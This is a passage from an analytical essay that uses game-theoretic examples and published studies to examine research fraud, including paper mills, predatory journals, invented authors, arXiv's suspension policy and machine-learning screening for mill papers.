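If the two researchers compete for a new job or grant in every round, an honest one can threaten to cheat forever once her rival does. By the formula for repeated games, this threat deters a rival whose discount factor is at least (0.5 − *g*)/(0.5 + *g*), which is 0.25 when *g* is 0.3 and 0.67 when *g* is 0.1. If he sees no value in honest work, *g* is 0 and the threshold is 1, which is higher than anyone's discount factor. He gets half a point a round whether both cheat or both are honest, so the threat doesn't deter him, although he loses his advantage once she retaliates.

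A rival who does value honest work may still play only one round. A hospital doctor, for example, may need a single paper for a promotion and never plan to write another. His discount factor in research is zero, so a threat to compete with him less honestly next year does not deter him.

Other fraudulent papers have invented authors, who can't be punished. Brzozowski and Chung found that language models asked to invent experts keep producing the same few names, and they searched for those names among published papers. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), they report 1,655 records on Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, that are attributed to two journals that don't exist. The most frequent author is Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Somebody uploaded nearly all the records in March and April 2026, at about 25 a day, with publication dates between 2020 and 2023. Real people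 have these names, but Brzozowski and Chung found none working in the stated field at the stated institution.

*The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a company that used AI to generate what it sold as human medical research. Its website named Elena Vasquez as the founder. The company removed her after Maiberg reported on it, but it could replace her in seconds.

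Expulsion deters a cheat only to the extent that he would lose by returning under a new name. In Chakraborty's game, the threat of expulsion deters a researcher with a secure career even if colleagues catch only 4 per cent of cheating. If he can return at once under a new name, no rate of detection will deter him. Suppose newcomers earn nothing for one round, until colleagues have seen their work. He then loses 2.7 points by returning under a new name and gains 1 point by cheating, so colleagues have to catch 37 per cent of cheating to deter him. If newcomers earn nothing for three rounds, 14 per cent is enough. However, honest newcomers also have to wait, which is hard on young researchers.

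arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, uses exclusion in this way. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the year, arXiv may accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added their names without asking.

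This should work well on physicists who need arXiv for the rest of their careers. It does less to deter people who check the output just enough to remove the obvious signs. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says detection tools don't stay useful for long because the models improve and users adapt. The growing number of suspect papers also strains arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, who have to spend time even on offenders who can't be deterred.

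Exclusion can sometimes undo a chain reaction. Suppose all ten researchers are cheating and their university dismisses one of the two committed cheats. The researcher who puts up with eight cheats now sees only eight, so she returns to honest work. The researcher who puts up with seven now sees seven and does the same, and so on until only the other committed cheat is left. If the university had dismissed the researcher who puts up with eight, everyone else would have kept cheating. A fake paper doesn't show which kind of cheat wrote it, so the university might easily dismiss the wrong person. And if people are slower to return to honesty than to abandon it, the university may have to dismiss both committed cheats.

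### Researchers who want a particular answer

Some competitors care a great deal about the result but don't share the goal of finding the truth. A company may want its drug to look effective whether or not it is, unlike Bright's truth-seeking fraudster, who lies for an answer she believes. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models a community of honest researchers who share their results, and finds that adding one member who never gives up his bias prevents the others from ever settling on the truth.

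In a simplified example, an old drug works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one for 45 per cent, but nobody knows the new drug's rate yet. Nine honest researchers each try the new drug on ten patients a year, and a tenth, biased researcher reports six successes in ten every year. After one year the pooled results show 46.5 successes in 100 on average, so the honest researchers go back to the old drug. After four more years of the biased researcher's reports, the pooled success rate is just above 50 per cent, and the honest researchers try the new drug again. They soon drop it, later return to it, and repeat this cycle for ever. The biased researcher has so much influence because the others stop collecting evidence once they think the old drug is better.

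Holman and Bruner explore two solutions. In one, researchers choose whom to trust, so they can stop listening to the biased member. In the example this would work, but slowly. An honest researcher testing a drug with a 45 per cent success rate would get six or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time, so one year's report does not prove bias. After ten years, the biased member has reported 60 successes in 100, which an honest researcher would get less than 1 per cent of the time. The method also requires him to have a record under one name, because if he published each year's trial under a different author, colleagues would see only ten unremarkable results from different people.

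### Organised cheating

Paper mills sell papers to people who need them for their careers. *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of 18,710 paper mill advertisements, also collects earlier reports of prices. A Russian company advertised places on author lists for 180 to 5,000 euros from 2019 to 2021, and a 2025 investigation of several mills found prices between 20 and 1,500 dollars. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, the first and last places cost the most, and the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. The buyer then no longer risks rejection by reviewers.

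Richardson and colleagues point out that an honest project can fail after years of work, which makes a small fee for a guaranteed publication tempting. Paper mills can offer such guarantees because some editors help them. Richardson and colleagues examined the 276,956 articles that *PLOS One* had published since 2006 and flagged 45 editors, mostly because they had accepted far more retracted or criticised papers than chance would explain. These editors made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors and handled 1.3 per cent of its articles, but 30.2 per cent of those it later retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

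Some of the flagged editors sent most of their own papers to one another. Bornmann and Osório credit the shadow of the future, the prospect of dealing with each other again, with keeping collaborators honest. It also helps cheats cooperate, because an editor who rejects a friend's fake paper can expect the friend to reject his in return.

Exclusion works poorly against organisations. Databases such as Scopus can drop a journal, which makes it useless to customers whose employers count only papers in listed journals. Richardson and colleagues studied the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business whose website listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. Scopus later dropped 33 per cent of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5 per cent of all the journals it covered. But in May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and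 then replaced them. Its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

Scopus and its competitor Web of Science each drop about a hundred journals a year, and Richardson and colleagues estimate that ten times as many publish paper mill products. They calculate that the number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, retractions every 3.3 years, and all scientific papers every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase sixteenfold in six years and retractions only three and a half times. But Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growth may come from people looking harder.

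Predatory journals take authors' fees without properly reviewing their papers. The analytics company Cabells lists more than 19,000 of them, according to Chakraborty's Leiden Madtrics post. Bornmann and Osório call such publishers free riders because they benefit from the reputation of academic publishing without adding to it. The researchers who publish in these journals are a more mixed group. Chakraborty says that many are inexperienced researchers in poorer countries who face the same pressure to publish as everyone else but get less guidance, and that some mistake predatory journals for legitimate open-access ones. A researcher who pays such a journal to print a sincere study is not a committed cheat and needs advice more than punishment.

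### Machine-written papers

Language models have made fake papers cheaper to produce. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, notes that paper mills used to employ people with PhDs to prepare their articles and now have AI write them. AI can also generate realistic datasets by learning from data that honest scientists share. According to *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, mills download public data, run it through a standard analysis, and add a machine-written introduction and discussion.

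The cost of producing a manuscript matters because journals reject most mill papers, according to *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*. If journals accept one mill paper in twenty and an accepted paper sells for 1,000 dollars, each manuscript brings in 50 dollars on average. A mill that pays a writer 300 dollars per manuscript loses money, but one that pays 5 dollars for machine-written text makes a profit. If reviewers accepted only one in a hundred, the average would fall to 10 dollars and the second mill would still make money. Reviewers would also read a hundred manuscripts for every one it sold.

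A submission fee of the kind discussed earlier would help here. A fee of more than 45 dollars would put the cheap mill out of business if one in twenty of its submissions were accepted. An honest author whose papers have an even chance of acceptance would pay the fee twice, on average, for each accepted paper.

AI saves honest researchers less work than it saves cheats, because somebody still has to run the honest researcher's experiment. The temptation to cheat can therefore grow even when the rewards for publishing stay the same. People also no longer need a paper mill to fake a paper. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), the journal editor Anna Wexler calls it "depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI. Using AI to write up a real study isn't fraud, but an editor who can't tell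 which colleagues ran their studies may begin to suspect all of them.

Mathematics raises a different problem because AI systems can now solve research problems and write up the results, so a machine-made paper can be correct. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns that a group could train one system to pick important questions and others to try to answer them. Even if the systems solved only a small percentage, the group would have a steady supply of papers to sell.

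These papers would add to mathematical knowledge, so a rival who cared only about good theorems would not object to their content, but she would still lose the job to somebody who had bought them. Checking the proofs wouldn't expose the buyer, since the proofs would be correct. A hiring committee would have to find out whether the applicant understood the papers, for example by asking technical questions at the interview, as Colquhoun suggests.

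### Whether honest researchers can ignore them

Fake papers can harm honest researchers even if hardly anyone reads them, because a paper that barely affects the literature as a whole can still decide who gets a job. Some fakes do attract little attention. Brzozowski and Chung describe a profile on the website ResearchGate that listed 35 papers in unrelated subjects, from oil refining to farming, some with invented co-authors. By May 2026 nobody had cited any of them. Fakes also seem to be a small part of the literature. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* quotes estimates of between 1.5 and 5 per cent and concludes that the resulting bias may be "relatively minor", though this conclusion concerns a measure based on the volume of published research.

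Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a program on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and a similar number of presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 9.87 per cent as possible mill papers. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the flagged share passed 10 per cent in 2022, so these papers aren't confined to obscure journals.

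A flagged paper resembles a mill paper but may be genuine. The program wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of genuine papers in one test and about 1 per cent in another. If those rates held for the whole literature, the true share of mill papers would be about 7 or 10 per cent, respectively. It could be lower still, because most of the genuine papers in the tests came from elite journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions, and ordinary honest papers from elsewhere may look more like mill products. The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022, perhaps because journals became better at stopping them, or because mills switched to AI and stopped using the templates that the program recognises.

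If a tenth of the papers in a field are fake and a researcher picks five at random to build on, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one is fake. An experienced researcher would choose better than that, so the reply is fair for specialists who know which laboratories to trust. It is less fair for a doctoral student or someone new to gastric cancer research, where the program flagged 22 per cent of papers.

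Fake papers also take up the time of people who never cite them. According to Richardson and colleagues, some publishers report that as many as one in seven submissions probably comes from a paper mill. Mills may send the same manuscript to several journals at once, so several sets of editors and reviewers may read it. Honest authors wait longer for decisions as a result.

A fake paper that nobody reads can still get someone a job if the employer only counts papers. In the example at the start of this section, the cheat gets the job because the committee prefers his longer list, whether or not any scientist believed the papers on it. If the committee ignored his papers, as other scientists do, he would gain nothing by buying them.

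How much an honest researcher loses depends on whether she competes with people who buy papers from paper mills. A physicist applying to a department that reads candidates' work may never lose anything to a paper mill. A junior doctor who did her own study competes with buyers directly if her colleagues bought theirs and promotion requires a publication.
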